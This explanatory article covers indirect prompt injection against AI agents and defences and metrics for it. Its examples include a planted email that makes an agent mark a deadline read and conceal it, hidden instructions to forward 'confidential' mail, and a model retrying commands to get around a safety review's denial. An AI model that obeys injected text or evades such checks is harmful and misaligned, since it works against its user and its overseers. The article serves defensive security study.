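# How well frontier AI agents resist attack under recommended settings

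## What counts as an attack on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account. A user might ask it to find the urgent messages in an inbox or fix a bug, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out. To do this, it has to read text that the user did not write, such as web pages, incoming mail, shared documents and code from public repositories. Attackers can plant instructions in this text, and the agent may follow them as if they had come from the user. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection.

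*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full statement of the attack. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. The paper showed that an attacker could instead leave text where the model would later retrieve it, without using the system directly. In tests on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4, text on a web page could steer the assistant even when human visitors could not see it. The paper also introduced the first taxonomy of these attacks, covering delivery (a page that waits for retrieval, an email sent to the target, a snippet that the victim copies and pastes) and harm, including data theft, fraud, false summaries and messages that spread from one mail assistant to the next.

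### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, and carries out actions such as opening files and sending mail. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness gathers the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the working environment and the user's request. A server arranges these into one prompt and converts it into a sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model continues the sequence with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A long job can repeat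 this loop hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user.

Halfway through a task, the prompt holds the developer's rules, the user's request and a large amount of outside text in one stream. Each item is labelled with a role, such as system, developer, user or tool, which indicates how much weight it should have.

Bolin also points out that an agent's closing message is only part of its output. A coding agent's main output is the set of files it has changed. This matters for security because a user may read the message and never look at the files.

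### An attack on an email assistant

For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which people attacked agents in 41 invented scenarios. One scenario goes like this.

A user asks an AI agent to check for urgent mail. The inbox contains a genuine message about a critical deadline and an attacker's message that looks like ordinary marketing. The attacker's message includes an instruction to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. When the agent calls its mail tool, the harness appends the contents of the inbox to the prompt, including this instruction. If the attack works, the model's next output is a tool call that marks the deadline message as read, and the harness executes it like any other. The agent then summarizes the rest of the inbox, so the user sees nothing urgent and misses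 the deadline.

The attacker had no password and ran no program on the victim's machine, and the agent used a tool it was entitled to use, so the attack doesn't look like a break-in. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's assigned task for this reason, and in most scenarios they counted an attack as successful only if the agent's reply also concealed it. Most agent products show a history of tool calls, but it is long and tedious, and few people will read it to check a summary that seems fine.

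Attackers in the competition had more information than real attackers usually have. They could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would first have to find out, or guess, that a deadline message existed. But some attacks need much less knowledge. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example that an attacker could send unchanged to a thousand companies: a vendor inquiry with instructions in white text on a white background. The user has asked the agent to draft replies to meeting requests, but the hidden instructions are to first forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address.

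### Who attacks whom

In both email cases, an outsider attacks the agent and the user is harmed. People often confuse indirect attacks with two other kinds that come from the user.

In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the developer's or operator's instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a customer who tells a car dealer's sales bot to forget its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. Users also try to make applications reveal their confidential instructions, and in both cases the business that runs the application bears the loss.

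A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse, such as drafting a phishing email. The victims are typically people outside the conversation. Wallace and colleagues point out that a jailbreak often contradicts nothing else in the model's input, because it targets behaviour the developer trained into the model.

| Attack | Attacker | Who is harmed | What the attacker tries to override |
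|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who writes something the agent will read | Usually the user or the user's employer | The user's request |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The developer or operator of the application | The application's instructions |
| Jailbreak | The user | Mostly people outside the conversation | The model's trained refusals |

Whether text counts as an attack depends on who wrote it and whom it targets, regardless of how it entered the prompt. If a user pastes a snippet from an attacker's website into a chat, the snippet is an attack on the user even though it arrives in the user's own message.

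Usage in the field is looser than this. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many people now take it to mean jailbreaking. He argues that this confusion leaves users exposed, because developers who think the problem is a chatbot embarrassing its maker conclude that it doesn't concern them.

### Data and instructions in one stream

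Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types part of a database command into a form, a poorly written program inserts that text into its own command, and the database runs the result. The well-known fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine cannot interpret the text as a command.

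Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model predicts the most likely next token from all the tokens so far. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter regards the request as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model receives both as tokens, and both affect its prediction. Role labels don't change this, because they are also part of the token sequence. A model can learn to respond to them, but the input format doesn't force it to.

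A developer also cannot cut off the influence of outside text, because the agent's tasks require it. A summary, for example, has to depend on the page it summarises.

Opinions differ on how far the comparison with older software holds. Wallace and colleagues compared the situation to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges, and noted that computing had solved such problems with levels of access. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it encourages developers to wait for a fix that may never arrive. He instead calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party can trick into using them on its behalf. He argues that although ordinary programs with this flaw can be fixed, developers can only make attacks on language models less likely and limit their effects.

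His argument is sound, but it establishes only that the format offers no guarantee. A model without any guarantee might still resist nearly every attack, so how often attacks succeed has to be measured.

### The instruction hierarchy

Developers have tried to use training to make up for what the format lacks. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy in which system messages outrank user messages, which in turn outrank third-party content such as search results. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one.

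They taught this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to fulfill the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. To produce injections for the conflicting examples, they trained another model to write them into search results and rewarded it whenever the target model followed one. Resistance improved sharply, even against jailbreaks, which they had left out of the training data. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests.

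OpenAI currently ranks instructions by source, in the order system, developer, user, tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) formally defines how to resolve conflicts between ranks. The rule starts with the set B₀ of all possible responses and goes down the ranks. At each rank i, Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy that rank's instructions. If Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ have any responses in common, those become the new set Bᵢ; if they have none, the instructions at that rank drop out and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. For example, if a developer forbids a mathematics tutor to give away answers and a pupil demands just the answer, no response satisfies both, so the pupil's demand drops out. If the pupil instead asked for an explanation in Spanish, that request would stand, because the tutor could follow it without giving away the answer.

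Read literally, the rule fails to protect agents where they most need it. A planted instruction to mark a message as read doesn't contradict "check for urgent mail", and a response could satisfy both. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by assuming, in their training data, that any instruction that appeared during browsing or tool use should be ignored. But they also wanted an agent to follow a link that a web page invites it to click, if the link leads to what the user asked for, and they warned that a model that never followed lower-ranking instructions would be much less useful. A user who asks an agent to install a program according to its manual, for example, wants it to follow instructions written by a stranger. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user, and attackers will write theirs to influence that judgement.

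Training can improve a model's judgement about which instruction to follow. Guo and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. An attacking model wrote conflicting messages and revised them after seeing how the target responded, while a short program checked whether the target had followed the higher-ranking instruction. OpenAI had found that a language model used as the judge introduces its own mistakes. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the trained model resisted in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8%, a large gain that still left failures in roughly one case in eight. The score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86.

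In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why a trained ranking of roles can fail. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell the labels apart from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. But when they applied it to a conversation about gardening, the style of the text affected the result more than the label did. The classifier assigned the model's own reasoning to the reasoning role with an average probability of 85% with the original labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text.

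The same measure of internal confusion tracked real failures. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In the agent tests, ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time against every model but one, while injections written to resemble a more trusted source succeeded 56 to 70% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that training taught these models to recognise familiar attacks but did little to make them track where text came from. They tested OpenAI models of the GPT-5 generation and earlier, so the rates are dated. The mechanism is harder to dismiss, because it would explain why a model can do well on known attacks and badly on a new one.

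The harness can make an attack more effective by labeling a stranger's words as system or user text. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models give such text more influence than tool output even without deliberate training, because replies in ordinary training conversations usually follow the higher-ranking text.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes an instruction hierarchy with five ranks, while earlier published methods used three or four. But developers do not claim that training solves the problem. Anthropic rewards its models for resisting injections in simulated web pages and adds detectors to its products, but still states that no browser agent is immune.

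### What makes an injection dangerous

The harm an injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The theft needs all three, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, the access lets the agent fetch the data, and the outside channel lets the agent send it to the attacker.

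In practice, the outside channel is the hardest to close, because an agent can pass data out by requesting a web address, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed reported flaws by blocking the particular channel used, which doesn't protect users who open a new one by combining tools from several suppliers. An email assistant inherently meets all three conditions because it reads private mail, reads mail from strangers and sends mail.

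An attack can also do harm without stealing anything. The missed deadline required no outside channel, and no secret left the inbox. Such sabotage requires only that the agent reads untrusted text and can act. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 accordingly describes the combination of private data and the ability to act as especially dangerous. It also notes that attacks can scale, since a single text on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, even if the attacker doesn't know whose agents those are.

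David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. He endorses a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An email assistant could then read a stranger's email but could not forward, delete or mark anything in response. It would have been safe from the fake marketing message, but it would also be unable to do a fair amount of what people want from an email assistant.

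## What is a recommended configuration?

An attack that works against the model alone can fail against the product, because the harness can include detectors and limits on what the agent may do. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which safeguards were running. Developers and testers use terms such as "default settings", "recommended configuration" and "with safeguards", but these have no agreed meaning and cover at least four different setups.

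### Four meanings

The simplest setup is the bare model, called through an API (the interface other software uses to send it prompts) with no system prompt or extra detectors. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a model is bare. In a comparison of frontier models, Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards but tested its competitors' models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, through public endpoints that may have had their own safeguards.

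Most people use a model through a product with its default settings. The product adds a system prompt, tools and whichever safeguards the developer has switched on.

Developers may also report results for the strictest setting they offer. To test Claude Opus 5 against attacks in a web browser, Anthropic used the harness of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. It tested the model without safeguards and with auto mode, which it calls its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode combines probes, which inspect incoming content for planted instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Cowork always runs the probes, so no Cowork user has the version without safeguards, and users who leave auto mode off have the probes but not the classifier. Anthropic did not test this configuration because it wanted to compare the raw model with its safest setup.

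Finally, a company can build its own agent on a developer's model and follow the developer's advice about prompts, permissions and isolation. The advice leaves many choices open, so two companies that both follow it can build very different systems.

Products also change while their settings keep the same names. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an early version of auto mode stopped Claude Code from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists pushes to that branch among the actions allowed by default. The early version also ended an unattended run after repeated blocks, whereas the current one lets the agent continue without the blocked action.

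The configuration can even depend on the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, so that it can refuse more requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

### Instructions and training

The system prompt is in place before any outside text arrives. It can address any behaviour the developer can describe, but it cannot block anything, because the model may follow the attacker's text instead.

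Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests more safely on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than over the API without a system prompt. In simulated conversations about election manipulation, however, the model responded appropriately 91% of the time in both settings. A company that builds on the API has to write its own safety instructions if it wants this kind of protection.

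Trained resistance comes with the model wherever it runs. It applies to everything the model reads, including text that no detector has flagged. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained the agent in its Atlas browser:

1. OpenAI trained a second model to write injections. This attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which returned a full record of how the browser agent would reason and act after reading it.
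2. The attacker used the record to revise its draft, and could repeat this several times before settling on a final attack.
3. OpenAI trained the browser agent against the attacks that worked and released the new version to all Atlas users.

One of the attacks was an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The results of Ye and colleagues suggest that this layer of defense is weakest against attacks unlike those in training.

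### Checks on incoming text and outgoing actions

In auto mode, a probe scans the result of each tool call before the model reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request. The probe does not remove the text, so a false alarm does little harm because the agent can still use the page. But a real attack also reaches the model, which may follow it despite the warning. An injection that reads like ordinary content may not trigger a warning.

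An action classifier checks what the agent is about to do. Claude Code first checks each tool call against the user's own rules, which can allow it, forbid it or require the user's approval. Most file reads, and most edits within the project folder, then go ahead without review. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, which is a language model. In the design Anthropic described, a fast first pass outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second pass reasons about the same material and may allow the action.

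The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removed tool results because an attacker's text arrives through them. For example, if a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to do so, the classifier can detect that the user didn't ask for them to be sent, even though it never receives the file.

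This separation is weaker in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the extension's automated check can see the latest screenshot, which can contain an attacker's words. In December 2025, Google described a stricter design for its Chrome agent, in which a separate model compares each proposed action with the user's goal and sees a description of the action but not the page.

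The classifier can still miss dangerous actions. In the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the branch's history, but the classifier might treat the request as consent. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch the agent's overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, of which it had real examples, although the same check applies to injections.

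An action check can't prevent harm that requires no action. For example, if an injection makes an email assistant leave a deadline out of its summary, there is no tool call for the check to block.

After a block, the agent receives the refusal as a message and can look for a safer way to finish the task. Whether it does so depends partly on its cooperation. Codex has a similar check called Auto-review, in which a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a sandbox. OpenAI tested how its models respond immediately after Auto-review denies a request. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. In interactive sessions, Claude Code limits repeated attempts by going back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

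### Asking the user

A confirmation prompt shows the user an action and waits for approval. It can in principle stop any attack that requires a visible action, because the user knows what they asked for, but it works only if the user reads it.

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than individual commands. In an experiment by Anthropic, most paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

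The trigger for the permission prompt also matters. Cowork requires the user's permission before it permanently deletes a file, in every mode. OpenAI gives its agents instructions on when to pause for confirmation, for example before making a purchase or sending certain messages, and describes this policy as the default for users. The model has to recognise when to ask, and an injection that has taken control of it might also keep it from asking.

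Anthropic reports that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than users do, yet it tells users to review high-stakes changes themselves and to switch Cowork to manual approval for sensitive accounts. The finding and the advice could both be right if people review more carefully when they know a mistake could do serious harm. The experiment can't show whether they do, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at risk.

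### Limiting what the agent can reach

A network check blocks requests to destinations that aren't permitted, so even an agent that an attacker fully controls cannot send data to them. In Claude Code, commands that run in a sandbox have no network access by default. The agent has to name the hosts that a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and approval applies only to that command.

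Cowork applies a similar limit to links. Its web-fetching tool accepts only addresses that came from search results or the user. This should make it harder to send private data out through a web address.

These checks don't cover every channel. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that Cowork's network permissions do not apply to web search, web fetching or tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside software. They don't apply to the Chrome extension either. A check on the destination alone will also let the agent send private data to a permitted site, even if the attacker can read what it posts there.

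A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network addresses. The computer enforces these limits regardless of which instructions the model follows, so a sandbox still works when every defence that relies on the model's judgement has failed. Without one, a command can do whatever the user's account allows. Anthropic notes that a shell command the user approves in Claude Code can write anywhere the user can.

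Cowork runs the agent's code on Anthropic's servers, in a temporary environment that cannot reach the user's home or company network. The agent can still read the user's email and act through connected apps if the user has granted that access. When the agent clicks and types on the user's own screen, no sandbox separates it from what is there.

For this reason, isolation has to go together with limits on permissions. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which the company published in October 2025, is a rule for setting them. It concerns three properties that an agent may have:

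- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' messages in a private inbox could draft a reply, but a person would have to approve it before it was sent.

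The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more kinds of harm, because its last property includes any change the agent makes as well as sending data out. It would apply, for example, to the assistant that marked a deadline message as read. A combination that the rule permits can still be unsafe. An agent that reads public web pages and posts on a public forum may have no private data to leak, but a planted instruction could still make it post falsehoods.

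### Defaults and off switches

Auto mode became the default in Claude Code in August 2026 for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless the model is too old to support it or the organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data. Those sessions start in manual mode, as do unattended runs unless the deployer chooses another mode. Since there may be nobody to answer a prompt during an unattended run in manual mode, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval, unless the deployer has supplied a rule or a program that approves it.

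In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps. It is already the default when Claude in Chrome runs as a Cowork session in the browser's side panel. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that the agent may not take in any mode, such as making purchases, creating accounts or carrying out instructions found in emails and web pages. The last rule forbids the agent from obeying injected prompts, but it only helps if the model or a classifier recognises the instruction as one to ignore.

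OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment for signs of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that the model's developers and users don't intend. It describes the model's training as the main protection and this monitoring as an additional layer. Google's December 2025 design for Chrome has the agent ask the user before it makes a purchase or sends a message.

The safeguards differ in how easily a user or deployer can lose them:

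| Protection | Where it is present by default | What can remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's own products | A deployer uses the API without writing one |
| Trained resistance | Wherever the model runs | An attack differs from those in training |
| Probe | Every Cowork session, and auto mode in Claude Code | A deployer builds a system without one |
| Action classifier | Most interactive Claude Code sessions, and the Cowork side panel in Chrome | The user chooses a mode that skips all approvals |
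| User confirmation | Permanent deletions in Cowork, and certain consequential actions by OpenAI's agents | The user approves without reading, or the model fails to ask |
| Network limits | Sandboxed commands in Claude Code | A tool bypasses the limits, or the list of permitted hosts is too broad |
| Sandbox | Code that Cowork runs in the cloud | In Claude Code, the user never turns it on |

Many users turn protections off, so actual use can differ greatly from what a developer recommends. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. It gave this figure when it announced that auto mode would be the default, so the share may have fallen since.

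### Advice to deployers and users

A deployer has to make some decisions that the developer cannot. The classifier in auto mode initially trusts only the project the agent is working in, so Anthropic asks organisations to list the code repositories, storage and web domains they trust. The classifier will block some routine work if the list is short, but each addition gives an attacker another place to send data without being blocked. Organisations can also write rules that forbid an action outright, which apply before the classifier checks it.

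Independent advice relies less on classifiers. Willison (2026) discusses a case reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which auto mode let a malicious program start and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. He agrees with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent when an attack is a real possibility. They recommend monitoring the agent, restricting its network access, and keeping passwords and access keys out of its reach. Anthropic also offers a sandbox, but describes it as high-maintenance because the user has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. The disagreement is mainly about how much convenience to give up for a limit that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

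Developers also advise people to restrict what they use agents for. In 2025 OpenAI told Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites whenever a task allowed it, and to avoid broad requests, such as asking it to review their email and do whatever was necessary. When a request is broad, the agent can more easily mistake a planted instruction for part of the task.

Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or process medical information. It gives the same advice about work accounts that contain sensitive company data, which would rule out many office inboxes. Using Claude in Chrome to answer mail from such an account goes against Anthropic's advice even when every recommended safeguard is on.

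## How is resistance to attack measured?

The same test can produce very different figures depending on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate among 13 models. But participants found at least one working attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35%.

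### What the rates count

Suppose a tester runs n scenarios and makes m attempts on each.

- The attempt-level rate is the number of successful attempts divided by n × m.
- The scenario-level success rate is the share of the n scenarios in which at least one of the m attempts succeeds.
- Success within k attempts is the probability that an attacker who may try k times succeeds at least once, usually averaged over the scenarios.
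- The attack resistance rate is the share of scenarios in which every attempt within the attacker's budget fails. It equals 100% minus the scenario-level success rate for the same budget.

Publications use "attack success rate" for more than one of these rates. Dziemian and colleagues use it for the attempt-level rate. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) defines it as 100% minus the attack resistance rate, which makes it a scenario-level rate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacker's first 150 queries in 87% of scenarios, which gives an attack success rate of 13%. That 13% can't be compared with the 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

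The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try out a text, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues report the success rate as a share of tries, which is 3.2%, while the share of submissions is 12.8%.

### From one attempt to many

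If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that when p is 1%, this probability reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. They warn that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks or for requests that differ in difficulty. Using an average success rate for p assumes that all the scenarios are equally hard.

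Published results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios using Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario, and 0.56% of them succeeded against the model with extended thinking and no added safeguards. The formula predicts at least one successful attack in 67% of the scenarios, or about 27, but Shade succeeded in only 13.

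The table below adds three cases. Two also come from Anthropic: a test of Opus 5 operating a computer's graphical interface, and a run of Gray Swan's fixed-attack benchmark on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The third comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which repeated attacks on a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for five malicious tasks.

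| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts (k) | Predicted success within k | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

The prediction is too high every time, and unequal difficulty would explain why. If half of the scenarios in a set fall to 2% of attempts and the other half never fall, the average rate is 1%. At that rate, the formula predicts that 87% of scenarios will fall within 200 attempts, but at most half can. In general, 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens out as p rises, so its average over unequal scenarios is never greater than its value at the average p. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the expected share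 of scenarios that fall, as long as attempts on each scenario are independent.

Two systems with the same average attack success rate can differ in how well they withstand a persistent attacker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, using harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. They sampled 49 responses to each request under each of many settings, some of which made the model's output more random. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest levels of randomness. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the output became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

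The effect of many attempts is also hard to predict from a few. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), success on any one jailbreak prompt approaches certainty exponentially as attempts increase, but the average over many prompts can approach it only as a power law, which is much slower, because some prompts have tiny success rates. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for these differences by assuming that the prompts' success rates follow a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. The average probability of success within N attempts is then 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. A tester can estimate α and β from a few attempts per prompt. The estimate is least reliable for the hardest prompts, because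 a small test will record no successes on them and so provide little information about how their success rates are distributed.

A tester who has kept the result of every attempt can estimate the chance of success with fewer attempts without such a model. If s of M attempts on a scenario succeeded, a random selection of k of the M attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − C(M − s, k)/C(M, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this kind of calculation and warns that it represents an attacker's chances only if the attempts are genuinely different. One of the paper's experiments sent the same text a hundred times to a model with its randomness switched off, so the responses differed only because of small variations in the computation. The paper recommends that testers report how many responses were distinct.

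An adaptive attacker revises each attack after seeing how the target responds, so its attempts are not independent either, but here the dependence can favour the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues ran a group of AI agents that shared notes on what had worked. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries, so the formula predicts 74% after 320, the maximum allowed. The reported figure was 66%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a weaker model that resisted in 34% of scenarios after 150 queries, the prediction and the result were both 10%. Unequal difficulty should have left both models above the prediction, so the attacker probably improved as it went along. But the test had only 100 scenarios, so the gap for Argon could be chance.

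### What clustering means for a defender

In the computer-use test, Shade made 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 across 14 scenarios. About 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5% over 200 attempts, so a random sample of 15 of those attempts would include at least one success about 70% of the time.

Failures can be easier to defend against when nearly all of them involve one kind of task, because the defender can require approval only for that task. But the average success rate of 0.54% understates the danger from an attacker who can choose the scenario. An attacker who discovers the weak scenario will keep using it, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt.

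The damage also differs between scenarios. CAISI's five tasks included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious script, and demanding a ransom for the user's largest files after stealing them and deleting the originals. Their combined success rate of 57% gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom. CAISI found that the script task, which could enable many further attacks, succeeded often, and it recommends examining results for each task as well as the average.

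### What zero successes prove

In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each and the safeguards of auto mode switched on. The true success rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a test would have a 5% chance of recording no successful attacks. For 129 independent scenarios, this means solving (1 − p)^129 = 0.05, which gives p of about 2.3%. With 95% confidence, an attacker like the one in the test would succeed in no more than about 2.3% of comparable scenarios, given ten attempts at each.

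The same calculation on the 1,290 individual attempts gives a limit of 0.23% per attempt, but this tighter limit holds only if the attempts are independent. Ten attempts on one scenario share the same user task and harmful goal, so when one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, all ten would provide no more information than one. The successes in the computer-use test were so concentrated that independence is hard to assume.

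The word "comparable" also limits the claim. Anthropic chose the 129 scenarios, and no calculation can extend the result to tasks unlike them or to a better attacker. The result is also weak evidence about a more persistent attacker, because if each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success, ten attempts will all fail about 95% of the time.

Results from small test sets are even more uncertain. An attack succeeded in one of the 14 computer-use scenarios, so the upper limit on the success rate is about 30%. Even if no attack had succeeded, the limit would have been 19%.

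### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

All these calculations assume that somebody has correctly sorted successes from failures. The most repeatable method is a program that inspects what the agent did. Kurakin and colleagues compare the agent's next tool call with the one the attacker wanted. The tool's name and any numbers must match exactly, and any text must match almost exactly. This kind of check can miss an agent that does the same harm in a different way. It also cannot detect whether a summary misleads the user.

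For questions of that kind, testers often use another language model as a judge. Dziemian and colleagues combined the two methods in 32 of their 41 scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, which always included concealment. An attack passed only if it scored above 7 on every criterion. The researchers based this threshold on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data.

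A concealment requirement makes sense because a user who learns of an attack may be able to limit the damage, but it also lowers the count. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about 53% of those also passed the model judge, which gives the reported rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5 the share that passed was 24%, so its rate of harmful actions was roughly four times the reported 0.5%. Telling the user afterwards cannot undo some harms, such as sending private data to a stranger. Testers should therefore publish the rate both with and without the concealment requirement.

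A weak judge can make a measured success rate badly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tried to jailbreak three small open models by translating harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. When they counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the attack worked 96.0% of the time. When they used a language model to assess whether the response gave specific and convincing help, the success rate was 2.7%. Many of one target model's responses only translated the request back into English.

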